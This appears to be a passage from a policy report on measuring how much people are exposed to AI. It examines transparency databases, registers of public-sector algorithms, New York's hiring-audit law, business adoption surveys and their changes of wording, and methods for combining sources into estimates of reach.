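The database is also a poor way to count AI-generated posts. One of its content types is "synthetic media". X chose it for almost all of its 218,000 statements, while TikTok never chose it, despite having 1.3 billion labelled AI videos.

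The median filing delay was 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year. A monthly chart based on filing dates could therefore show a surge in moderation when platforms were only filing a backlog.

Researchers have been finding such problems since the database opened. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) checked the first 100 days and found that platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) concluded that the structure left them a lot of discretion. In July 2025 the Commission gave the database and the summaries matching categories. This made large-scale comparisons like the one by Trujillo and colleagues possible, but the numbers still did not agree. On 2 December 2026 the Commission held a workshop on the database and the summaries with the largest platforms and national regulators (*Workshop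 on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*).

### What a perfect database would still leave out

Even if every platform filed accurately and on time, the database could not show how many people had a post restricted, because it contains no user identifiers. TikTok filed about 169 million statements and reported 178 million monthly users in the EU, or 0.95 statements per user. That could mean almost every user had one post restricted, or that 1 percent of users had 95 posts restricted each. TikTok knows which is closer, because it has to notify each author. If platforms added the number of accounts that received at least one statement to their summaries, governments would know how widely moderation affects people who post.

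The database also leaves out every post that a program checked and left up. Suppose two platforms each file 5 million fully automated removals in a month, but one platform's filter checked 50 million posts and the other's checked 5 billion. Their records would look the same, although the second filter made a hundred times as many decisions.

The summaries give a little information about what filters miss, because platforms have to report their systems' recall (also called sensitivity). Facebook reported 0.52, so for every 52 rule-breaking posts its systems caught, they missed about 48. YouTube reported 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for adverts. A filter that missed 998 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts would be of little use, so YouTube probably calculated the two figures in different ways. Platforms measure their own recall, and nobody outside can repeat the measurement without the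 posts.

The database is least useful for measuring what readers missed. It records when each post was made and when it was restricted, which gives a rough idea of how long people could have seen it. On Pinterest the median gap was 372 days, so many readers may have seen those pins before they disappeared. When a platform removes a post within a minute, as with Joan's comment, the post has had almost no readers, and nobody can observe how many it would have had. Platforms also do not file a statement when a ranking program puts a post three-hundredth in the queue, because they only have to file one for posts that break the law or the platform's rules.

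### Lists of systems

*Record Sufficiency* calls the statement of reasons the most developed example of a record with prescribed content for each decision. Nothing similar exists for the software that scored Joan's application. The nearest equivalents are lists of the systems that organisations run:

| Record | Latest count | Who has to file | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 descriptions (June 2026) | Public bodies, at the government's urging | Many bodies have published nothing |
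| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 136 records | Central government, in phases | Most of the wider public sector |
| US federal inventory of AI uses | 3,611 uses (April 2026) | Federal agencies | State and local government |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | Duties start in December 2027 | Companies that provide the systems | Everything until then |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | No central list | Employers and employment agencies | Employers that decide the law doesn't cover them |

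The counts don't show which countries use more AI. The Dutch register has over ten times as many entries as the British one, though the Dutch population is about a quarter of the size, partly because it includes municipalities and simple algorithms. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) classes 41 entries as high-risk AI, 653 as "impactful" and 757 as "other".

The same dashboard shows that 513 organisations had joined by June 2026, but some, including the cities of Maastricht and Zwolle, had published nothing. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions. Only two of the regional public health services had published any, and a citizen cannot tell whether the rest use no algorithms or have not yet described them. The classification is also uncertain. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority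 found organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms.

The British standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Departments had published records of all such tools they had identified by March 2025, a total of 125 according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. That exercise left out the departments' associated public bodies. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since counted 136 records from 73 bodies. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the rollout was still under way.

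The US federal inventory of AI uses more than doubled in a year, from 1,757 to 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the earlier figure at roughly 2,133, which would make the growth 69 percent instead of 105. NASA alone went from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the larger increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

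Agencies also no longer have to describe widely used commercial tools individually, so the inventory lacks detail on the chatbots and office assistants that most federal employees would come across. The entries that matter most for the public are the 445 that agencies call "high-impact". Agencies have to test these systems and give people a way to appeal, but AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found an appeal process recorded for only 16. The others may have one that the agency did not record.

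None of the records in force lists the software that private companies use for credit or insurance decisions. The EU's database should eventually cover some of it, because systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

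EU lawmakers kept the requirement that companies register a system even if they think it is exempt from the high-risk rules, as Pinsent Masons reports. Without it, companies could have kept their systems off the register by their own judgement. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for some systems already on the market, so the early entries may miss older software that is still making decisions. Because providers register products, a single entry for a hiring program could represent one employer or five thousand.

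### The hiring law in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to covering Joan's application. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city has had to have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. According to Langley (2026), *NYC Local Law 144*, the penalty for a first violation is $500.

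Few employers appear to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for them at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so they found no audit for about 95 percent of the employers.

That result is hard to interpret because the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. An employer may decide that it doesn't because, for example, a human makes the final choice. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may use one that it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law. The 5 percent who posted audits are therefore a minimum for the share of these employers that use screening software, and the study gives no maximum.

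The city has done little to narrow this down. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* says the agency found none. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the number of posted audits could rise even if no employer starts using AI.

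### From systems to people

A list of systems becomes a measure of exposure only when someone adds the number of people each system reaches. The calculation is simple:

cases affected = caseload × share of cases the system touches

The caseload is the number of claims, applications or patients that an institution handles in a period. Public bodies usually know this number because they report their work and pay staff to do it. The share of cases that go through the software is harder to find. A benefits office may run its software on every claim, or only on new claims in two regions.

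Risk assessment in the probation service is a good example, because it affects people who are unlikely to know about it. In February 2026 the Dutch service was in the news for its use of faulty algorithms, in Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The following figures are invented. A probation service carries out 50,000 assessments a year. Officers run the software in 80 percent of them, but set its score aside in one in eight of those, so the score plays a part in 70 percent:

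50,000 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 35,000 assessments

To get from assessments to people, we also need to know how many people had more than one. Suppose that 30,000 people had one assessment and 10,000 had two. If each assessment has the same 70 percent chance of involving the score, someone with two has a 1 − 0.3² chance, or 91 percent, of being affected at least once:

30,000 × 0.70 + 10,000 × 0.91 = 30,100 people

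If the same officer handles both assessments and always treats the score the same way, the total is 40,000 × 0.70, or 28,000. Either way, the total is roughly 30,000, or 0.2 percent of a country with 15 million adults. A survey of 5,000 adults would identify only about ten of these people, even if all of them knew about the software and mentioned it.

Errors in the share matter less here than in correcting a survey, which magnifies them. If the true share is 60 percent instead of 70, the number of assessments falls proportionally, from 35,000 to 30,000. A sample of a few hundred case files would be enough to estimate the share to within about five points.

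An estimate of exposure depends on whether it includes people whose case the software cleared. If a fraud filter checks 100,000 benefit claims and sends 2,000 to an investigator, the larger number measures exposure and the smaller one measures how many people faced a further check, so a ministry should publish both. The estimate also depends on how it combines systems, because someone on benefits may also be on probation, and a simple total would count them twice.

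### Whether to make disclosure compulsory

The British government argues that its register of algorithmic tools builds public trust. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) adds that public bodies can learn from each other's tools. The register's history is a stronger argument for it. It opened in early 2022 and held six records by spring 2024. The government then made it mandatory for central departments, and a year later it held 59. Most of the new records were presumably for tools that departments already had and the voluntary register had missed.

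Making publication compulsory helps measurement because, if someone checks compliance, a health service with no entries should have no systems. We can't infer this when publication is optional, or when it is compulsory but nobody checks, as happened in New York.

Opponents have reasonable concerns about security, but these are a reason to keep a system's rules secret, and rarely its existence. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* exempts information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or let people "game" a process. Someone who knew which details trigger a fraud check could avoid them. But a benefits office would not help anyone cheat by publishing that software checked 100,000 claims last year.

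The cost of an entry is harder to judge, because the public debate contains few figures for it. Staff have to find the systems, describe them, get legal clearance and update the entry, which takes time away from running the service. The American decision to group common commercial tools was meant to reduce this work and let agencies concentrate on high-impact uses.

Registers also fill up with entries of little interest to the public. The Dutch Algorithm Register includes a tool that checks satellite data for radio interference, and lists a trial of Microsoft Copilot in a municipal office as an "impactful" algorithm. Some entries leave the impact assessment field blank. A reader who wants to know which systems decide about people has to search through 1,450 descriptions, and a body that files ten harmless entries can look more open than one that files a single important entry.

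Requiring a caseload figure with each entry would let readers sort the list by the number of people affected, which would put the satellite check at the bottom with zero. Agencies could save time by filing tools with no cases in a single line. The requirement would not help Joan unless it also covered private employers, because the firm that rejected her would not be on any of these public-sector lists.

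## What business adoption statistics measure

The firm that rejected Joan isn't on any public list, but a statistical office may still survey it. Whether the firm counts as an AI user depends on who fills in the form and how the office words the question. In the United States, the wording has changed twice in a year.

### How the American and European surveys work

The main American source is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws about 1.2 million employers a year from its business register, generally taking the same percentage from each industry in each state. It invites a sixth of them every two weeks, so each firm gets the survey once every twelve weeks. The sample leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and government bodies, so the results cannot include a benefits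 office that runs fraud software.

The survey is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of firms, or 117,000, answered in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added extra questions on AI. The Bureau compensates by grouping firms by state, industry and size, and giving more weight to respondents from groups that answered less often. But it uses only three size groups, and the top one includes every firm with 20 or more employees, so an insurer with 25 staff can stand in for one with 25,000 that did not respond.

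Firms can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know", and the Bureau keeps the last group in the denominator. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of firms said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the Bureau's figures. A typical round gets about 20,000 answers, which gives a sampling margin of roughly 0.6 points. The "do not know" answers create more uncertainty than sampling does. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reported for the Federal Reserve that they made up 10 to 11 percent of responses in late 2025. If the share is still about 10 percent, all of those firms use AI, and every other firm answered correctly, the true rate would be about 35 percent.

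In the EU, Eurostat coordinates a survey of enterprises with at least 10 employees. It asks whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, for any business purpose, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In the latest results, for 2025, 19.95 percent said they used at least one, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

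### How far the wording moved the American figure

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". Both versions gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples.

The series began at 3.8 percent of firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). Allen's figures imply it had reached about 9.6 percent by September 2025. The first survey with the new wording, about two months later, gave 17.3 percent.

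Under the old question the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, so two months of growth would explain about 0.65 points of that jump. The new wording therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 7.7 points. The rate then took almost eleven months to rise as much again, reaching 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

The new wording raised some industries' figures proportionally much more than others'. Allen found a rise of 47 percent (10.6 points) in professional services, which include law and accounting, and 159 percent (7.5 points) in manufacturing. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI could already say yes to the old question because it is producing a service, but a factory that used AI only to write its adverts could not. Multiplying every old figure by 1.8, the overall ratio, would overstate the rate for professional services and understate it for manufacturing.

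The second change had a political cause. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The Bureau also changed the examples, and now lists uses such as marketing, customer service and pricing instead of techniques such as machine learning. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, prints all three questions. The unfamiliar name may confuse respondents, while the familiar examples may remind them of uses they would have forgotten, so their effects could partly cancel out.

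The share of firms answering "yes" went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0. Before the wording change, it had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, but with a lot of noise, including a 1.4-point fall in early 2026 when the wording stayed the same. Any effect of the new wording on "yes" answers is therefore too small to detect so far. The share answering "do not know" did rise, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). If the Bureau had given the old wording to a random half of one panel, it would have had about 10,000 answers to each version, enough to measure the effect to within about 1.2 points.

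Some readers also mistake the Bureau's survey of firms for a survey of workers. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted answers to the old question by employment and presented the result, 11 percent and falling, as the share of Americans using AI at work. The article called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". But the 11 percent were people employed by firms that reported using AI to produce goods or services. In a different survey that month, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. The article also stressed a sharp fall among firms with over 250 employees. By October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI when asked the broader question.

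### Comparing America with Europe

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms and 20 percent of EU enterprises reported using AI. Surveys of workers, however, show higher use in the United States, and St. Louis Fed researchers suspected that the questions put to firms caused the discrepancy.

Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21 percent use it in production, so the rate of use for any purpose is about five times the rate for production. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. The researchers applied the European ratio to that figure and predicted that 34 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose. When the Bureau broadened its question that November, 17 percent reported using AI.

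The researchers' main explanation is that firms shown a list of eight technologies recall uses that they miss when asked a general question. Consistent with this, the Bureau's extra surveys with longer lists found higher rates. The figures for professional services suggest that American firms may also have understood "producing services" broadly. If so, the old question already covered much of what European firms report under marketing or administration, and the fivefold ratio never applied to the American firms. Under either explanation, the two-point gap between the official figures is not evidence that European firms are ahead.

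### Firms, jobs and workers

Weighting firms by employment raised the adoption rate in the study of 850,000 US firms, and it still does. The table combines Allen's breakdown of American firms with Willison's average of the six surveys to early October 2026. The rate in the top row is the mean of the rates for four smaller size groups.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
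|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Firm-weighted: 0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23 percent

Employment-weighted: 0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 = 34 percent

The second figure is probably too low, because the biggest firms in the bottom row employ the most people and tend to use AI the most.

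Other surveys count other things, and their results for late 2025 range from 12 to 78 percent:

| Survey | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Employees of those firms | 32% |
| Census Bureau | Firms whose staff use AI for work tasks | 23% |
| Census Bureau | Employees of those firms | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, asking executives | Employees of firms that use any of seven AI technologies | 78% |
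| Atlanta Fed, asking executives | Employees of firms that generate text with language models | 54% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, asking workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Gallup, asking workers | Workers who use AI daily | 12% |

Allen compared three of these surveys and thinks the gaps come mainly from which firms each one samples and whether it counts firms or people. This explains the difference between 18 and 32 percent well, but not the difference between 32 and 78 percent, because both of those rates are employment-weighted. The Atlanta Fed's rate is 69 percent even without weighting.

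Differences in what the surveys ask and who answers probably explain more of that gap. The Atlanta Fed's list includes robotics and data processing with machine learning, so a factory with one robot may be counted as using AI. Senior executives may also know more about their firm than whoever responds to the Bureau's email, or they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen raises both possibilities. Asking the same firms both questions would help separate the effect of the question from that of the respondent.

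The two figures of 41 percent agree only by coincidence. The Bureau's figure counts everyone who works at a firm where staff use AI, including people who never use it, while the worker survey counts only those who use it themselves. The figures would describe the same people only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. That is very unlikely. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even in occupations where generative AI is common, fewer than half of workers use it for their tasks. If half the staff at those firms used AI, they would make up about 20 percent of all workers. The other 21 percent counted in the worker survey would have to work for employers that answered "no" or "do not know", or that the Bureau does not survey, such as government.

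Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* reports that 12 percent of them used AI daily, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. The Real-Time Population Survey also found 12 percent using generative AI daily. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both surveys rely on self-reports.

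Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms use AI and that over two-thirds of executives use it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### What the person answering for the firm does not know

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire asks one respondent to answer for all of a firm's domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions. To answer accurately about AI use, that person has to know whether colleagues use it on their phones.

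Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee whom the Inquirer interviewed, consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. The company didn't ask him to, and it hasn't stopped him. Home Depot may well report using AI for other reasons, but if an employee at a small hardware shop did the same without the owner knowing, the owner could honestly report that the shop used no AI, even though its customers were getting advice that came partly from a model.

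Allen doubts that such "shadow AI" still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates of adoption. This argument is reasonable for the Atlanta Fed's figures but weaker for the Bureau's, in which 23 percent of firms have staff who use AI for work tasks and 18 percent use it in a business function. Part of that gap exists because the question about staff covers six months and the main question covers two weeks. But Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI at some firms that had not formally adopted it.

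Unapproved use is even harder to count, because workers who don't know their employer's AI policy cannot tell a surveyor whether they are breaking it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) reports that 59 of 65 staff at one software company either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details, including 31 of the 36 who used AI most often. The 65 were volunteers at a single firm, so the share elsewhere could be very different.

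Firms can also buy AI without noticing. Suppose a dentist pays for booking software whose supplier has added a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The Bureau's definition of AI includes predictive analytics, so the correct survey answer is yes, but the dentist thinks of the software as a calendar and answers no. The "do not know" group does not include such firms, because it contains only people who realise they are unsure.

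### Why firm adoption is not public exposure

In a hypothetical country with a million residents and 1,000 firms, 50 firms use AI, so business adoption is 5 percent. One of the 50 is a mobile network that serves 700,000 people and runs every call through an AI fraud filter, so at least 70 percent of the population is exposed to AI.

In a second country of the same size, 800 of the 1,000 firms use AI, but only to draft internal minutes. Adoption is 80 percent, and these firms expose their staff to AI but none of their customers.

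Changes in adoption over time can mislead in the same way. If the mobile network switched off its filter and 20 joiners started using AI for their accounts, adoption in the first country would rise from 5 to 6.9 percent even though most of the public's exposure had disappeared. Weighting by employment wouldn't fix this, because a network with few staff can have many customers.

The Bureau's winter questions on business functions come a little closer to what a government needs. Among firms that use AI, 52 percent use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and 41 percent in IT. Marketing reaches the public, while strategy and IT mostly stay inside the firm. The form also lists customer service and human resources, which would cover the delivery company that wrote to Joan and the employer that rejected her. Writing and editing is the most common staff use of generative AI, at 85 percent,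 but the figure doesn't distinguish a memo from a letter to 10,000 policyholders. The Bureau already encourages firms to give estimates, so it could ask roughly how many customers or applicants received something that AI wrote or decided.

National adoption figures also miss foreign firms. In Romania, 5.2 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025, the lowest share in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A Romanian who spends an hour a day on TikTok sees a feed ranked by AI no matter how few local firms use it.

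### The EU's 75 percent target

The EU wants at least 75 percent of its enterprises to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. An enterprise that uses any one of the three counts, so a country could reach the target without any more firms using AI.

Suppose 60 of every 100 firms in a country use cloud services and 20 of those 60 also use AI. Progress towards the target stands at 60 percent. If AI use triples to include all 60 firms, progress is still 60 percent. If instead 15 firms that use none of the three technologies move their accounts to the cloud, the country reaches 75 percent while AI use stays at 20 percent. The EU would probably not meet the target through AI use alone. If AI use kept growing by 6.5 points a year, as it did in 2025, about 52 percent of enterprises would use it by 2030.

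Progress toward the target shows that more firms are buying modern computing, which matters to a ministry worried about productivity, but not how many people deal with AI or whether it makes decisions about them. The target could even distract a government from people's exposure to AI. Grants that helped 1,000 small firms buy chatbot subscriptions could raise the figure noticeably, while an insurer that automated ten million claims would add at most one firm, and none if it already used the cloud.

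### What adoption statistics do well

Adoption statistics show trends well when the question stays the same. Across 24 surveys with identical wording, adoption rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between November 2025 and October 2026, far more than the sampling error. Firms are also fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and in July 2026 between 21 and 22 percent were.

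Adoption rates are also comparable between countries when every country uses the same list of technologies, as in Eurostat's survey. Differences in translation or in who filled in the form can't explain all of the gap between Denmark's 42 percent and Romania's 5.2 percent. Smaller gaps, such as the one between Poland (8.4 percent) and Bulgaria (8.5 percent), are less certain.

The breakdown by industry is probably the most useful part for a government concerned with exposure. Allen's figures for the end of 2025 ranged from 8 percent of firms in accommodation and food to 30 percent in finance and 37 percent in information. A regulator could use them to decide where to send auditors and whom to ask for caseloads. For example, Kent Applied found that doctors' offices and other outpatient services used AI at about twice the rate of nursing and residential homes, so a health ministry with few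 inspectors might start with outpatient services.

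## Combining sources into an estimate fit for a decision

A health ministry may know that many outpatient clinics use AI without knowing how many patients this affects. No single source gives that number, but a government can use each source for what it measures well. The simplest way is to estimate exposure separately for each channel, such as search summaries, ranked feeds or automated customer service, and then combine the estimates.

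### One channel at a time

The estimate for a channel needs three ingredients:

- how many people use the service
- how often AI acts when someone uses it
- how often each person uses it.

Surveys can supply the first, because people can usually say which services they use. Audits or an institution's own records supply the second. The third should come from tracked panels or logs. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces (2025)* cites research in which Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how many times they visited it.

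Suppose that each use of a service has a chance *s* of bringing the person into contact with AI. The chance that one use brings no contact is 1 − *s*, and the chance that *n* uses in a row bring none is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

P(at least one contact) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Multiplying this by the share of people who use the service gives the channel's reach. For software that makes decisions about people, the caseload calculation gives the reach.

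### Testing the method on search

Pew's tracked panel can be used to check the formula. In March 2025, panel members averaged about 77 searches each, with an 18 percent chance of a summary per search. From these averages, the formula predicts that fewer than one person in four million would have seen no summary. In the tracking data, 58 percent of the panel were shown at least one.

The prediction fails mainly because it gives everyone the average number of searches. Suppose one person makes 20 searches a month and another makes none. Their average is 10, which gives a predicted reach of 86 percent. But the first person has a 98 percent chance of seeing a summary and the second has no chance, so the expected reach is 49 percent. Each additional search raises a person's chance by less than the one before, so averaging use before applying the formula overstates reach whenever people's use differs.

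People differ a lot in how much they search Google. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the Pew team, reports that all of the panel's Google searches came from 647 of its 900 members. The other 253 made none on a tracked browser, so the measured reach of AI summaries in Google results could not have been higher than about 72 percent of the panel.

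The people who did search also varied in how often they searched. According to SparkToro's *New Research*, which uses a panel of American desktop users, people who search Google make 126 searches a month on average, but the median is 53. About a third make 1 to 20, a third make 21 to 100, and the rest make more. If searchers are spread evenly within the two lower bands and each search has an 18 percent chance of producing a summary, 78 percent of the lightest group would get at least one, as would nearly everyone in the other two groups. That comes to 92.5 percent of searchers, or 67 percent of the whole panel.

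Summaries are also more common on some types of search than others. Pew Research Center found them on 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8 percent of the shortest ones. Suppose people in the two lighter groups mostly make short searches and see summaries on only 8 percent of their searches. The heaviest group would then have to see them on about 20 percent of theirs to keep the overall share at 18 percent. Reach among the lightest searchers would fall to 53 percent, and the estimate for the panel to 60 percent.

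| What the estimate assumes | Predicted reach |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes 77 searches, each with an 18% chance | Almost 100% |
| 28% of people make no searches, and the rest make many | 72% |
| Searchers vary as in SparkToro's panel | 67% |
| Lighter searchers also see summaries less often | 60% |
| *Tracked figure* | *58%* |

The last step relies on a guess, because nobody has published how often light searchers see summaries. SparkToro's panel also covers only desktop computers, while Pew's includes phones. An analyst who did not know the tracked figure should therefore report a range. If the share of people who search is uncertain by three points either way, and the rate for lighter searchers is between 8 and 18 percent, reach is between about 58 and 69 percent. This range is well below "almost 100 percent", but it is roughly right.

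### The rate at which AI appears

Audits of the same search engine produce very different values of *s*. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found AI answers on 67 percent of their American searches in 2025. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found them on 97 percent of its English searches. The main reason is probably that the studies used different searches. Aral and colleagues sampled from nine collections of real searches, one made up entirely of questions, while Pew used whatever its panel members typed. Google also expanded the feature during 2025.

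The choice of *s* affects dose more than reach. With SparkToro's spread of searchers, raising *s* from 18 to 67 percent raises the panel's estimated reach only from 67 to 71 percent, because almost everyone who searches regularly sees a summary even at 18 percent. But the average person's dose rises from about 14 summaries a month to about 52. A government that needs to estimate dose should therefore use searches that people actually made.

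Selected searches are better for decisions about a particular topic. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit that found AI summaries on 84 percent of searches about pregnancy and baby care. A ministry worried about medical advice to pregnant women should use that figure rather than the 18 percent for searches of all kinds.

A fixed set of searches can also track a trend well. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025, so any change came from Google and not from what people typed. The share of American searches that returned an AI summary rose from 42 to 67 percent, and the worldwide share for searches about Covid rose from 1 to 66 percent. Summaries appeared on 7.4 percent of searches in Iceland and on none in France, so a government cannot use another country's figure.

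### Adding up the channels

Suppose that in one month search summaries reach 58 percent of adults, automated customer service replies reach 40 percent, and ranked feeds reach 70 percent. The last two figures are invented. The share of adults reached by at least one channel depends on how much the three groups overlap.

If everyone in the two smaller groups also uses a ranked feed, the total is 70 percent, the lowest it can be. If the groups overlap as little as possible, the total is 100 percent, since the three figures add up to 168 percent. If the channels are independent, meaning that people who use one are no more or less likely to use the others, the share missed by all three is 0.42 × 0.60 × 0.30, or about 8 percent, and the total is about 92 percent.

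The independence assumption is probably wrong. *Modeling Website Visits* (Hitz and Evans, 2016) studied which of 99 popular websites 19,436 Americans visited in a month. A statistical test rejected independence for 98 percent of the pairs of sites. Nearly all the strong correlations were positive, so people who visited one site were more likely to visit another. If AI channels behave the same way, the people one channel misses are often missed by the others too, and the true total is below 92 percent.

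Part of this pattern comes from differences between groups, which an analyst can allow for. Suppose half the adults are younger, with reaches of 80, 60 and 90 percent, and half are older, with reaches of 36, 20 and 50 percent. The averages are still 58, 40 and 70 percent. Assuming independence only within each group gives a combined reach of 99 percent for the younger adults and 74 percent for the older ones, or 87 percent overall. Google's *Cross-Media Reach*, a help page for advertisers, describes a related approximation for combining television and online video when no panel measures both.

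Data on the same people would do better, even if each study covered only two of the channels. Suppose that linked records show these overlaps:

- 50 percent of adults met AI in both search and feeds
- 32 percent met it in both search and customer service
- 36 percent met it in both feeds and customer service.

The total is then 168 − (50 + 32 + 36), plus the share who met AI in all three, which has to be added back because the subtraction removes it completely. That share is at most 32 percent, the smallest overlap. It is at least 28 percent, because the two overlaps that include customer service users add up to 68 percent of adults, but those users make up only 40 percent. The total is therefore between 78 and 82 percent. Without the overlaps, it could have been anywhere from 70 to 100 percent.

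Linked data also show when one channel replaces another. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 American households on desktop computers. Twenty to thirty weeks after a household started using ChatGPT, its weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39 percent of their earlier average. Combining this year's chatbot use with search habits from before people had chatbots would therefore overstate the total dose.

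Advertisers have a similar problem, because they want to know how many people saw a campaign on television, online or both. In the UK, their trade body ISBA leads a service called Origin, which ISBA's *Origin Cross-Media Measurement* describes as measuring "deduplicated reach and frequency". Daily Research News Online's *Origin Completes Cross-Media Measurement Proof of Concept* (2022) reports that Origin chose the research company Kantar to build a panel that records television and online viewing in the same homes.

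The panel is too small to cover every campaign, so Origin combines it with the platforms' own data. Its model assigns each logged view to an invented person, so that the number of different people reached resembles what the panel shows. In *Cross-media measurement with Virtual People*, Koehler (2021) extended this method from online advertising to television. Because the people are invented, the platforms do not have to tell each other who watched what.

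A government could estimate exposure to AI in the same way, using a panel for the overlaps and company logs for the totals. However, platforms have a commercial reason to help advertisers count, but no comparable reason to help a government.

### Measuring a few people closely

Diet researchers have long had to correct people's self-reports. *Combining biomarker and self-reported dietary intake data (2019)* explains the calibration method, in which researchers take an accurate measurement from a small group of a study's participants and use it to correct everyone else's questionnaires.

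The Women's Health Initiative did this for energy intake in its Observational Study, which enrolled 93,676 American women past menopause. *Factors relating to eating style, social desirability, body image* reports that it recruited 450 of them between 2007 and 2009. The researchers chose that sample size by simulating how precise the corrected results would be. They included extra Black and Hispanic women, younger women, and women with a very high or low body mass index to see whether errors differed between groups. Only 20.6 percent of the women they invited and screened completed the study.

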